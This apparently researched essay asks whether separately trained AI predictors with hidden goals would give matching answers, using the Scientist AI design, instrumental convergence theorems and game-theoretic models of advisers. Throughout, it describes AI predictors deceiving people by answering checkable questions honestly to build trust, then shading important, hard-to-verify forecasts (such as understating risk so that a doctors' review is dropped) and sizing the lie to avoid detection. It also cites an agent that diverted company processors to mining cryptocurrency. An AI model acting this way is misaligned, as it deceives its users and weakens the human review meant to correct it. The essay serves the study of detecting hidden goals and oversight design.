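# Would AI networks with different hidden goals still give the same answers?

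## Why compare separately trained networks to look for a hidden goal?

A predictor, called an oracle in older literature, is an AI system that only answers questions, usually by giving the probability that a statement is true. Because predictors take no other actions, some researchers consider them safer than agents, which plan and act by themselves. But modern predictors are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from a long automatic adjustment of numerical weights rather than from written rules. That process might leave a hidden goal in the network, meaning a preference about the world that nobody specified. The predictor could then give answers that push events toward what it prefers.

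People mostly ask a predictor questions they cannot answer themselves, so they would have nothing to check an answer shifted by a hidden goal against, except perhaps another predictor's answer. In the disagreement test, developers therefore train several networks separately, ask them all the same questions, and treat differences between their answers as possible signs of hidden goals. Goals that arose by accident should vary from one network to the next, while the truth is the same for all of them.

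### How an answer acts on the world

A predictor affects the world through whoever relies on it. A health office that is given a 5% chance of an outbreak orders fewer vaccines than one given 40%, and the vaccines change how the outbreak goes. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) accept that the question-answering system they propose would also affect the world this way, and that if it had goals about the real world, its influence on users would be a concern much as an agent's actions are. The goal need not be sinister. They give the example of a system that maximises the long-run accuracy of its forecasts, for which a good strategy might be to make the world more predictable.

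Programs rely on predictors too. A guardrail is a check that blocks an output or action when its predicted probability of harm is too high. Suppose a coding agent proposes to run a script on a hospital's servers, and the guardrail uses a predictor to estimate the probability that the script will do serious damage. If the threshold is 1%, an estimate of 3% stops the script and an estimate of 0.5% lets it through, possibly without anyone seeing the number. A distortion of 2.5 percentage points would therefore reverse the decision, though it would hardly matter in a weather forecast.

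### The Scientist AI

The 2025 proposal is called the Scientist AI. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, created LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal, to build it. In July 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues published a formal treatment of the design, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*.

Its core is a network that estimates probabilities. Given a context $x$ and a statement $y$, the network returns a number $Q(y \mid x)$, which should be as close as possible to $P(y \mid x, D)$. This is the probability an ideal reasoner would give to $y$ after starting from a fixed prior, updating on a fixed body of data $D$, and learning $x$. The prior assigns starting weights to possible theories of the world, with more weight on shorter theories. An honest answer here is the one the evidence and the prior support, regardless of the answer's consequences. It can still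 be wrong, because the data may be sparse or misleading. A distorted answer differs from the honest one because the difference serves a goal of the network.

People wrote most of the training data, and people write with purposes. The developers therefore rewrite each uncertain claim as a record that somebody made it. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, gives the example of Ptolemy's claim that the Sun revolves around the Earth. The claim is false, but it is true that Ptolemy wrote it. A network trained on such records should learn to explain what people write without adopting their aims.

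Fornasiere and colleagues pair this estimator with a generator, a second component that proposes hypotheses and arguments. They reason that the generator can produce misleading or even self-serving arguments with little harm, as long as a neutral estimator evaluates them. Avoiding harm therefore depends entirely on the estimator's neutrality, so the estimator is the component to check for a hidden goal.

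In the 2026 version, the estimator is also used to check its own answers. It estimates how much releasing an answer, rather than staying silent, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, and the system withholds the answer if the rise reaches a set threshold. (Log-odds are the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the harm; going from 1% to 2% adds about 0.7.) An estimator that understated the harm could therefore let its own harmful answers through.

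Much of the safety argument depends on each question having one correct probability. The conditional probability of $y$ given $x$ is the probability that both hold divided by the probability that $x$ holds, so the prior and the data determine a single value unless $x$ has probability zero. In that case the ratio is zero over zero, and any answer satisfies the training objective. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues treat this as a weakness in the design, because something other than the evidence then determines which answer the network gives, and that could be a hidden goal. Their remedy is to refuse questions with contradictory or extremely improbable premises.

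Self-fulfilling forecasts create a similar problem, because more than one forecast can be accurate. Suppose a predictor publishes the chance that a bank will fail this month. A forecast of 5% keeps depositors calm and turns out to be about right, but a forecast of 90% starts a run and also turns out to be about right. In the 2026 version, the predictor instead estimates how likely the failure is given that the system publishes a particular figure. Each such question has one answer. Separate code, which people can inspect, then chooses among the figures that would prove accurate if published.

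The other main safeguard is consequence-invariant training, in which no training signal depends on what the network's deployed answers cause in the world. Training fits the network to a fixed dataset, with no feedback on whether its answers led to good results. By contrast, developers of today's chatbots reward answers for their effect on the people or programs that grade them. Under consequence-invariant training, a developer also may not save ten versions of the network and keep whichever forecasts best after release, because a version whose forecasts steered events would do well by that measure. Developers may still train the network to predict consequences, including those of its own answers, and may add what happens after release to a later network's dataset as ordinary records. Bengio and colleagues also state the condition formally as a symmetry, but the disagreement test can be understood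 without the formal version.

### Where a hidden goal could come from

LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* traces unspecified goals in current language models to the two stages of their training. The first teaches a model to continue human text, much of which expresses human aims, including the wish to stay alive. The second, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for getting results and so favours behaviour that pursues an aim coherently. LawZero calls the result implicit agency. As an example from real deployment, it cites a December 2025 preprint in which Alibaba researchers reported that one of their agents had connected to an outside address and diverted company processors to mining cryptocurrency. That system was an agent, not a predictor, and the episode is better evidence of behaviour nobody asked for than of a lasting preference.

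The Scientist AI design tries to close both routes by not starting its estimator from a language model and not training it afterwards with reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes. A practical gap remains, because the 2025 plan proposes adapting existing language models as guardrails in the short term, and those models have been through both kinds of training.

The other gap concerns the full design. Fornasiere and colleagues describe training as a path from a random network, too incoherent to have goals, to an ideal estimator that has none. They see the difficulty in between, where the network might pick up a goal, and real training always stops in that stretch. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that simplicity offers reassurance, because a theory of the world that includes a hidden agenda takes longer to write down, and ten extra bits of description cut its prior weight by a factor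 of 1,024. But that penalty applies to the theories the ideal reasoner considers, and the network only approximates that reasoner, with weights set by an optimisation procedure. Bengio and colleagues argue separately that if the network spent computing power on scheming, it would be less accurate elsewhere. This is plausible, but the argument is weaker if scheming takes little computing power.

The theorem in the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues bounds the probability that training yields a dangerous predictor, under assumptions about how rare such predictors are. They still list as a concern that a goal-seeking process inside the weights could give coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) likewise describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. Anyone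 who doubts the assumptions will want a way to check the networks that training produces.

### What the comparison can reveal

Suppose developers train several networks on the same data with the same prior. Each starts from different random weights and sees the data in a different order, and the networks never exchange information. Write $a_i(x)$ for the answer of network $i$ to question $x$. It has three parts:

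$$a_i(x) = h(x) + e_i(x) + d(x, g_i)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the honest answer. The term $e_i(x)$ is ordinary error, the amount by which network $i$ misses because its training was finite. The last term is the distortion, which depends on the question and on the network's hidden goal $g_i$. It is zero if the network has no hidden goal, or if the goal gains nothing from a different answer. Subtracting one network's answer from another's gives

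$$a_1(x) - a_2(x) = \big(e_1(x) - e_2(x)\big) + \big(d(x, g_1) - d(x, g_2)\big)$$

The test is attractive because comparing two networks' answers cancels out the honest answer, so whoever runs it does not need to know the truth. They only need to know how large the gap between two networks usually is on questions that don't bear on any hidden goal. If the observed gap is much larger than that, ordinary error is a poor explanation, and the gap may come from different distortions in the networks' answers.

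The networks should share $h(x)$ because the prior and the data fix it, provided each question has one correct probability. There is some small-scale evidence that separately trained networks converge this way. Fu, Liu and Tegmark, in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, trained many networks on standard physics problems and found that the networks' theories tended to converge as the training data covered more physical systems. Sometimes, though, the networks settled into distinct groups with different theories. In the disagreement test, such a split would be a false alarm, because it would produce a wide gap without a hidden goal. A gap is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove a hidden goal by itself.

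Separately trained networks should not share $d(x, g_i)$, because nothing in consequence-invariant training favors one outcome over another. If a goal still appears, it comes from accidents such as the starting weights, which differ between runs. This argument is weaker for guardrails adapted from language models, because networks that learned their goals from the same human writing may well have learned the same ones.

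A regulator asks two networks, A and B, for the probability that a planned copper mine will poison a nearby river within ten years. Suppose the honest answer is 30%, and that on neutral questions each network is typically off by about 1.5 percentage points, so two networks typically differ by about 2. Training has given A an odd, hidden preference for there being more refined copper in the world. A low forecast makes a permit more likely, so A answers 13%, which is the honest 30 plus 1 point of ordinary error minus 18 points of distortion. B also has a hidden goal, but the mine doesn't affect it, and B answers 29%. The regulator doesn't know the honest answer but can see a gap of 16 points where about 2 would be normal, which is reason enough to hold the permit and investigate.

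The gap does not show which network is at fault. A third network answering 31% would be evidence against A, although a majority can be wrong. The test also cannot rule out a hidden goal in B, because B's goal did not affect its answer to this question. Another question might reveal it.

The test is inferred from the Scientist AI design, and Bengio's group did not propose it. Their 2026 guarantee covers a single predictor, and they leave the case of several interacting predictors to future work. They do suggest many independent training runs, but to search for dangerous predictors among networks that fit the training target about equally well. That search could refute the claim that such predictors are rare, if the claim is false.

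The nearest precedent is Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which argued that people could get reliable answers from question-answering systems they do not trust by having diverse systems check one another. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, a 2025 essay that adapts the relevant part of it, lists conditions that make it hard for such systems to collude, including a large number of systems, different histories, restricted communication and one-off decisions. The essay also mentions that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky was urging publication of the idea around 1990. Drexler had in mind systems with different and often opposed roles, such as proposers and critics, whereas the disagreement test compares networks that all do the same job. A more recent related method, from Kalai's *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, compares the probabilities that several models assign to outputs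 to catch harms that people could not find by reading the outputs.

The equation for the gap also shows how the test could fail. The honest answer drops out because both networks share it, and so does any distortion they share. Two networks with entirely different goals can still gain from the same false answer. A prefers copper and B prefers something else, but either preference would be easier to satisfy if people trusted the network and gave it more influence. The thesis of instrumental convergence makes this claim about goals in general. Bengio's *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* describes the dangerous kind of predictor as one that biases its answers so that people give it more power or computing capacity. On a question where such an answer would help both A and B, both might shift the number the same way, and the regulator would see two networks in close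 agreement.

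## Why would different final goals favour the same answer?

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with a final goal. Suppose A's final goal is more refined copper in the world, and B's is for people to compute as many digits of pi as possible. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with final goals this different will still want many of the same means.

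The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argued that a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources unless its designers took special precautions. Nobody would have to program it to do these things. It would resist being turned off, for example, because it could not win games while switched off.

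*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defines a means as convergent if having it would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. Later papers quote this definition. Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such means, and his list includes staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged and acquiring resources. He also claims that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If both claims hold, we could infer little about what a system ultimately wants from the fact that it is very capable, but we might be able to infer a good deal about the means it will pursue.

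### Influence for a system that can only answer

A predictor cannot buy computers or copy itself. It can get most of the things on Bostrom's list only if people provide them, and people act on what it tells them. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) includes convincing other agents among the subgoals that help with many final goals. An ordinary agent can also pursue its goal in other ways, but a predictor can use those only by convincing people, so nearly any final goal gives it a reason to want people to rely on its answers.

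The goal has to depend on what happens after the present answer. The computer scientist Stuart Russell remarked that you can't fetch coffee if you're dead, but staying alive helps with that goal only until the coffee arrives. A network whose goal concerned only the current question would gain nothing from people trusting it next year.

Some questions concern the predictors' own standing. Suppose hospitals use A and B to estimate each patient's chance of an emergency return if sent home today, and a doctor reviews every discharge. The health ministry is considering dropping the doctor's review, and asks both networks for the probability that deaths after discharge would then rise by at least a tenth within two years. The honest answer is 20%, and the ministry will drop the review only if the answer it gets is below 5%.

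Neither network has any preference about hospital patients. But if the ministry drops the review, other ministries may do the same, and a later forecast about a copper mine or a national computing centre would take effect unchecked. Both A and B might therefore benefit if the ministry is told 4%. They would gain shared influence, meaning influence that benefits every network in the group. For this to be a reason to answer 4%, each network would also have to expect that it, or another network with the same goal, will still be in use once the review is gone.

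### Earning trust and then using it

The ministry would not believe A and B on such a question unless they had a good record. They build that record on questions that hospitals can check, such as whether a particular patient will be readmitted within a month. A false answer to one of these questions would barely advance the copper goal or the pi goal, and hospitals would rely on the network less each time they caught one. So the copper network, the pi network and a network with no hidden goal all answer honestly, and both distortions in the equation for the gap between two networks are zero. A regulator could compare thousands of these answers and learn that the networks are accurate on checkable questions, but not what they would say about the review.

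The review question has a different balance of gain and risk. The gain could last for years, and the risk of exposure is small because a single outcome cannot refute a probability. Even if deaths do rise after a 4% forecast, good forecasters also sometimes see events happen that they rated as unlikely. If A and B both answer 4%, each has lowered the figure by about 16 percentage points, and the regulator sees no difference between their answers. The economist Joel Sobel modelled a similar pattern in human advisers in 1985.

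Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* applies the trust-earning part of this reasoning to training. Training adjusts a model's weights when the model does badly. Suppose a model understands this and has a goal that it can advance only after training ends. If it does badly, training may change the goal, and the developers may not release the model. Doing well avoids both problems, almost whatever the goal is.

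Carlsmith makes a counting argument about which goals training is likely to produce. A model that does well because its goal is to do the task must have a fairly specific goal. A model that does well in order to get through training could have almost any long-term goal, such as one involving copper or digits of pi. Since there are so many more goals of the second kind, training might be more likely to produce one of them. He put the probability at about 25% that ordinary training methods would lead to this kind of pretence in goal-directed models sophisticated enough to attempt it.

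He was thinking mainly of models trained by reward. A model trained to predict a fixed dataset is penalised for inaccuracy instead, but its incentive is similar, because accurate answers cause little change to its weights or to any goal they contain. The argument assumes that doing well in training would protect the goal, which Carlsmith treats as uncertain. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* questions a different assumption, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

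### How many goals favour the false answer?

A small decision tree shows how goals chosen at random could favour the same false answer. If the network answers 20%, the review stays and only one outcome is possible. If it answers 4%, the review goes, and the network's later answers can lead to any one of three outcomes: a boom in mining, computing or hospital building. Each goal gives each outcome a value between 0 and 1.

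| Final goal | Review stays | Mining boom | Computing boom | Hospital building | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More refined copper (A) | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 4% |
| More digits of pi (B) | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 4% |
| As little change as possible (C) | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 20% |

A and B want the review removed for different reasons and would give different answers once it was gone, but on this question both do better by answering 4%.

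Suppose an observer knows nothing about a network's goal and treats the four values as independent random draws, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each outcome then has the same chance of being the best. Keeping the review is best for a quarter of randomly drawn goals, so the other three quarters favour the false answer. If the false answer opened up nine outcomes instead of three, 90% of goals would favour it.

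The network might get caught. Let $q$ be the chance that somebody exposes the false answer and the ministry switches the network off, and let being switched off have its own random value. The share of goals that favour the false answer is then

$$(1-q)\cdot\tfrac{3}{4} + q\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}$$

because the best of three random values averages 3/4 and a single random value averages 1/2. (The value of keeping the review is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the chance that the gamble beats it equals the gamble's average value.) A 20% risk of exposure lowers the share only from 75% to 70%. The effect is small because random goals rate being switched off no worse, on average, than anything else. If every goal gave it a value of 0, the share would be 60% at the same risk, and would fall to half when the risk reached one third.

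Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, without assuming any particular distribution of goals. They swap values between outcomes. If keeping the review is best under some goal, exchanging its value with that of the mining boom produces another possible goal, which favours the false answer. Every goal that favours honesty has such a partner, while a goal for which the computing boom is best favours the false answer both before and after the swap. Four different values can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and 18 of them favour the false answer.

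Turner and colleagues illustrate this with an agent at a fork. It can enter a room on the left or one on the right, or shut down for good. Past the entrance, each room has two positions. The agent can stay in either position in the right-hand room, but in only one of the two on the left. The right-hand room therefore offers a copy of every option on the left and more, so going right is optimal for more goals than going left. They measure power as the average value that an agent could obtain from a position across many possible goals. With random values between 0 and 1, power is 1/2 for an agent that has shut down and 2/3 for one in the right-hand room. They also prove that, for agents that maximise their long-run average reward, most goals make it optimal to avoid a shutdown state with no exit.

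The theorems concern agents that always choose the best possible course in a finite world whose state they can fully observe. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to carry over to less idealised agents, but they did not prove it. "Most goals" means most ways of rearranging the values, so the theorems do not show how often training produces each goal.

The tree also leaves out A and B's indifference to hospitals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) deal with this case directly in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. Their model divides the world into regions, and the agent's total score is the sum of its scores for each region. The agent can spend resources from one region in another. Suppose A gives the hospital region the same score whatever happens there. If resources taken from that region let A score higher elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal plan takes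 them. Even if A cares a little about hospitals, so that the best and worst outcomes there differ by, say, 2 points on its scale, A still takes the resources when they add more than 2 points elsewhere. In the discharge case, the resource would be influence over later decisions.

Some earlier writers had argued that cooperation is also a convergent goal, because most agents gain from trade. Benson-Tilsen and Soares agree, but only while trade brings the agent more than it could get in other ways. The same reasoning applies to a predictor's switch from earning trust to using it. The predictor trades honest answers for people's trust, and it has a reason to keep doing so until a false answer is worth more. Benson-Tilsen and Soares model a highly idealised agent that maximises perfectly, knows what its actions will do, and stands outside the world it acts on. They concede that the model may have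 little bearing on which strategies a limited algorithm would find.

### Useful is not the same as worth pursuing

The critics mostly accept that influence is useful for many goals, but they doubt how much this implies about behaviour. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become one because he values the wealth less than the time it would take. David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, says he has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Similarly, a network might gain if the review were removed and still answer 20%, because it also puts some value on accuracy or because the risk is too high.

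Thorstad mainly argues against the claim that AI systems would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The objection to the disagreement test requires much less ambition from the networks, which need only move a few important answers by a few points. His conclusion about catastrophe therefore doesn't refute the objection, but his reasons for doubting the counting arguments apply to it directly.

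Gallow's main theorem is that if an agent with random desires faces a single choice between two acts, with no choices afterwards, its desires are equally likely to favour either act. If choosing between 20% and 4% were like that, two networks with independent hidden goals would give different answers half the time, and the disagreement test would work well.

He does find a bias when choices lead to further choices. In one example, an agent can take the prize on display each day or wait for the next, and the game ends when it takes one. An agent with random desires is very likely to wait on the first day, because only one plan takes the first prize and all the others wait. The discharge tree has the same structure, so the theorem and the three-quarters figure are compatible. The plan that begins with the honest answer has an even chance of beating any one plan that begins with the false answer,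 but three plans begin with the false answer.

Gallow denies, however, that this is a bias towards power or survival. For example, an agent may have to choose between a safe option that ends the game and Russian roulette, which lets it choose again if it survives. Random desires favour roulette because it offers more possible later choices. He also finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. If removing the doctors made the future harder to predict, this second bias would push random goals towards the honest answer. The biases can be small. In his example with three acts that leave different amounts to chance, their probabilities of being chosen are 38%, 33% and 29%.

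The discharge tree probably exaggerates the bias, because it gives the honest answer only one outcome. In practice, a network that answers honestly keeps its reputation and continues to influence decisions. If the honest answer could lead to three outcomes and the false answer to four others, 4/7 of random goals (57%) would favour the false answer.

Thorstad has a more basic objection to counting outcomes. He adds a place called Dreamland to the fork that Turner and colleagues describe. Dreamland is a large set of connected states that the agent can never leave, where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there, and designers could make agents safe simply by offering it. The natural reply is that a sophisticated agent would see these states as nearly the same and value them alike. But then the number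 of states is a poor guide to what an agent will choose, which also undermines the argument that agents avoid shutdown because it is a single state.

The same complaint applies to the discharge tree. Splitting the mining boom into fifty slightly different booms, each with its own random value, raises the share of random goals that favour the false answer from 75% to 98%. If the outcome in which the review stays is split this way instead, the share falls to 6%. The world is the same in both cases, so the percentages are only as reliable as the list of outcomes.

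Thorstad also objects that counting possible goals does not show how likely training is to produce each one. He would help an old lady across the street rather than rob her, and it isn't luck that he lacks the opposite preference, even though it is just as easy to describe. This also counts against Carlsmith's argument. The objection is weaker for a predictor under consequence-invariant training, where any goal that appears may be closer to a random draw. But a goal that appeared by accident might just as easily be weak or short-sighted, and would then give the network little reason to build up influence.

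### Replies that don't count outcomes

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends part of the thesis using a different definition of power. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. Suppose the mining boom, the computing boom and the hospital building each have a one in three chance. With the doctors' review in place, the network's answers can shift probability between these outcomes by up to 2 points in any direction. Without the review, they can shift it by up to 10. The network keeps all its earlier options and can also move a little more probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. So every goal that is not indifferent between the outcomes is strictly better served without the review, which is a much stronger result than a three-quarters majority. Tarsney adds that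 such an agent would accept some risk to gain this power, if the risk were small enough.

It holds only if the greater power includes all of the lesser power and extends beyond it in every direction, and Tarsney accepts that real choices rarely look like this. For example, the doctors may catch some of the network's own errors, including some that could be bad for copper or for pi. Removing the review would then reduce the network's power in some ways while increasing it in others.

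Tarsney also proves that no single ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose in every case. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, an agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that is happy with all but one outcome prefers the first position, where it is certain to succeed, because the second gives it only a 5/6 chance. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second position, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. Two predictors could therefore both want influence but want different kinds. Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power than about agents in a world of many competing powers.

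Aaron Kingsley Clark's *The Veto Variable* (2026) starts from the fact that people can override an AI system, rather than from random goals. A goal that takes time to achieve is less likely to succeed if somebody may cancel it, so for almost any such goal, the system does better if people are less likely to step in. This is close to the discharge question, where the ministry is deciding whether doctors will keep stepping in. The argument holds only if the network treats both its goal and its own competence as settled. If it expects the doctors to correct its mistakes, their review helps it and the incentive may reverse. Clark also concedes that the argument gives the direction of the incentive but not its size, so it doesn't predict what a system will do.

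### From the same means to the same number

Clark mentions removal, compliance, making itself indispensable, and influence as possible responses for an agent that would do better without human override, and says the choice depends on the drawbacks of each. These responses could lead a predictor to give very different answers. Suppose that A, B and a further network D all want influence. A answers 4% so that the ministry drops the review. B answers 35% because overstating a danger makes it look careful, and the ministry may then trust it with larger decisions. D gives the honest 20% and waits for a question that matters more. The regulator sees a gap of 31 points between A and B, even though both are pursuing influence.

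Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that someone playing chess against a much stronger program can predict with great confidence who will win, but not the program's next move. Instrumental convergence supports predictions like the one about the winner, whereas the disagreement test compares the equivalent of individual moves.

The wiki article *Instrumental convergence* notes that two very powerful chess engines are more likely to solve a problem the same way than two weak ones, whose quirks might lead them to different solutions. By analogy, more capable networks should agree more often on questions where one false answer is clearly the best.

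The discharge question may not have a single best false answer, since any figure below 5% removes the review. A might choose 4%, to stay close to the honest answer, while B chooses 0.5%, to leave a margin in case the ministry is cautious. Those answers are 3.5 points apart, when a normal gap is about 2, and a careful regulator might investigate. To go unnoticed, A and B must both decide that this question is worth a false answer, both lower the figure, and end up within about 2 points of each other without communicating. A shared interest in influence makes it more likely that both will distort the answer. But it leads both to lower the figure only if removing the review is the best route to influence for both, and it does not explain why both would say 4% when 1% would also work.

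## On which inputs would the goals produce different answers?

Whether a network gives a false answer depends on the question as well as on its goal. The copper network has a reason to lie about a mine but not about a blood test, and some lies are much easier to expose than others. Comparing what a network would gain from a lie with the risk of exposure can show which questions networks with different goals would answer the same way.

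Suppose a network has earned trust worth $T$ to it, and would lose all of that trust if somebody exposed a false answer. As before, $q$ is the chance of exposure, which varies from question to question. Network $i$ distorts its answer to question $x$ when

$$c(x) + s_i(x) > q(x)\,T$$

The right-hand side is the loss the network should expect from lying, and the left-hand side is its gain. The gain is $c(x)$, the value of the false answer to every network in the group, plus $s_i(x)$, the additional value to network $i$ because of its own goal, which can be negative.

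Let $T$ be 100, and assume for now that nobody compares the networks' answers, because a network that expects a comparison takes a greater risk if it is the only one that lies. The three networks are the copper network, the pi network, and a chess network whose goal is for people to play as many games of chess as possible.

| Question | Chance of exposure | Gain needed to lie | Copper network | Pi network | Chess network | Answers |
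|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the smelter strike end tomorrow? | 0.9 | 90 | 30 | 0 | 0 | All honest |
| Will the mine poison the river within ten years? | 0.05 | 5 | 20 | 0 | 0 | Copper network differs |
| Will deaths rise if the ministry drops the doctors' review? | 0.05 | 5 | 40 | 40 | 40 | All give the same false answer |
| Will the copper network prove the most accurate of the three? | 0.05 | 5 | 40, by raising the figure | 20, by lowering it | 20, by lowering it | Copper network differs from the other two |

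On the first question, a high forecast would persuade the smelter's owner to keep the furnaces hot, which serves the copper network's goal. But the owner asks every day and learns the result the next morning, so he or she would soon notice a biased forecaster. A gain of 30 is far below the 90 that would justify the risk, so the copper network answers honestly even though the question is about copper.

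The mine question also concerns copper, but nobody will know the outcome for ten years, so the expected loss from distorting the answer falls to 5. The copper network gains 20 by distorting its answer, and the other two networks have no reason to distort theirs. The disagreement test works well in this case.

The review question offers shared influence. Each network gains 40 against an expected loss of 5, and all three lower the figure.

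The last question arises because the ministry plans to keep only one of the networks. This creates rival influence, which one network can gain only at another's expense. The copper network overstates its own chances, and the other two understate them. They have less to gain than the copper network because, if it loses, they still have to compete with each other. Suppose the honest answer is 33%, the copper network answers 55% and the others answer 15%. The large gap is useful to the regulator, but a majority vote would pick 15%, which is wrong.

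The networks differ by the same small amount on the smelter question and the review question, but for opposite reasons. To tell the two cases apart, the regulator has to know how easily somebody could expose a false answer and who would gain from it.

### What moves a question from one kind to another

People can change some of these numbers. On the review question, all three networks would answer honestly if the chance of exposure rose above 0.4. The ministry could raise that chance by running a one-year trial at 200 hospitals and asking for a separate forecast for each. The result at one hospital can't show that a 4% forecast was wrong. But if the honest figure is 20% at every hospital, deaths would rise at about 40 of them, while forecasts of 4% would lead the ministry to expect a rise at about 8.

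Experimental evidence supports treating the chance of exposure as the main deterrent, though it comes from people. Tergiman and Villeval (2020), in *The Way People Lie in Markets*, studied experts who advised investors over several rounds. Experts with a reputation to protect told fewer lies that investors could detect afterwards, but just as many deniable lies. Competition between experts with no reputation at stake led to more risky lies, which is discouraging for choosing which network to keep.

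The chance of exposure can also depend on whether a false forecast is too low or too high. If the copper network gives the mine a falsely low forecast, the mine goes ahead, and in ten years everyone can see its effect on the river. A network whose goal was to stop the mine would give a high forecast, the company would never dig, and nobody would learn whether the river had been in danger. Networks whose goals favour stopping an activity therefore run less risk of exposure than networks whose goals favour allowing it.

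*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) analyses a similar asymmetry. In its model, an AI agent reports how confident it is about a task, and a user then either pays it to do the task or does it herself. She finds out how well the agent performs only if she hires it, so an agent that expects to fail can report low confidence to keep her from seeing the failure.

They also prove that honest reporting by every agent cannot be a stable outcome in their two-round game. If users believed that all agents were honest, they would blame bad luck when a confident report was followed by failure, so an agent could bluff safely. Similarly, the more a predictor's good record leads people to trust it, the less likely they are to suspect a lie when a forecast is wrong. So $q$ may fall as the network earns trust and is asked more important questions.

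The answers also depend on $T$, the value the network places on trust. If $T$ were 30 instead of 100, the gain needed on the smelter question would drop from 90 to 27, and the copper network would lie even about tomorrow's strike.

A network's own goal can stop it from agreeing with the others. Suppose that dropping the doctors' review would also cancel a large order for hospital equipment containing a lot of copper, which would reduce the copper network's gain by 38. Its total gain from the false answer is then 2, less than the expected loss of 5, so it answers the honest 20% while the others answer 4%. If the cancelled order reduced its gain by 50, its total gain would be −10, and it would do better to push the figure up. Real questions are likely to mix shared influence with particular interests, and the networks agree on a falsehood only when the shared influence outweighs every network's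 particular objections.

The networks partly compete even over influence they share. The copper network gains from the end of the review only because it expects to steer later decisions towards copper, while the pi network expects to steer the same decisions towards computing. If ministries average the three networks' answers, a network that moves its own answer by 9 points moves the average by 3. Each network might then estimate its gain at about 13 instead of 40. That is still more than 5, so all three would lie, but the margin is much smaller.

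### How far to move the answer

So far each network has chosen only whether to lie. It also has to choose a figure, and the goal of removing the review may be stronger in one network than in another.

Suppose that hospitals decide for themselves whether to drop the review, and that each point off the forecast leads a few more to do so. This is worth $b$ to the network per point. A larger distortion is easier to notice, so let the chance of exposure be $0.0005\,m^2$ for a distortion of $m$ points, which is 5% at 10 points. With $T$ at 100, the network's net gain is

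$$b\,m - 0.05\,m^2$$

which is largest when $m = 10b$. A network for which each point is worth 1 lowers its answer by 10 points, from the honest 20% to 10%. A network for which each point is worth 1.4 lowers it by 14 points, to 6%. The gap is 4 points, where the normal gap is about 2, so the regulator might notice. The two answers stay within 2 points of each other only if the values of $b$ differ by less than 0.2.

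This spread disappears if the ministry has announced that it will drop the review whenever the forecast is below 5%. Forecasting well below 5% adds risk without any gain, so both networks do best just under 5%, however much the review matters to their goals. If the cut-off were secret, the spread would return, because networks with different stakes would probably leave different margins.

The form of the question also matters, because hidden goals have more room to affect the answers when the question asks for an exact probability. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses an adviser whose aims differ somewhat from the listener's. In equilibrium, the adviser in effect reports only which range the truth falls in. If the ministry asks its predictors only whether the chance is above or below 5%, it chooses to receive a similarly coarse report, and estimates of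 4% and 0.5% produce the same answer.

### Advisers who wait for an important decision

Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models a decision maker who faces a series of decisions, some more important than others, and depends on an adviser without knowing whether the adviser is a friend or an enemy. Only accurate advice can earn trust, so an enemy has a reason to give accurate advice on minor decisions. When a decision is important enough, the enemy does better to lie and lose that trust. The decision maker always finds out afterwards, so in the terms above $q$ is 1, and the enemy lies when the gain exceeds $T$.

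The model predicts that friends and enemies will be hard to tell apart on minor questions, however many the decision maker asks. Salonen and Wiberg (1987) give a numerical example in *Reputation Pays*. A board must fill a post for each of five terms. One candidate is reliably mediocre and worth 0.5 to the board. The other is worth 1 if he follows the board's preferred policy and 0 if he follows the opposite one, and the board puts the chance that he truly favours its policy at one in three. For a single term, the board would choose the mediocre candidate, since one third is less than 0.5.

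Over five terms, the board does better to take the risk. A candidate who secretly favours the opposite policy follows the board's policy for the first three terms because he values the post. In the fourth term he follows it with probability one half, and in the fifth, if he is still there, he follows his own. After three terms, the board still puts the chance that its appointee is on its side at one in three, because either kind of candidate would have followed its policy. If he follows it again in the fourth term, the chance rises to one half.

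A regulator can't tell from thousands of accurate past readmission forecasts whether a network has a hidden goal, because the network would have made the same forecasts either way.

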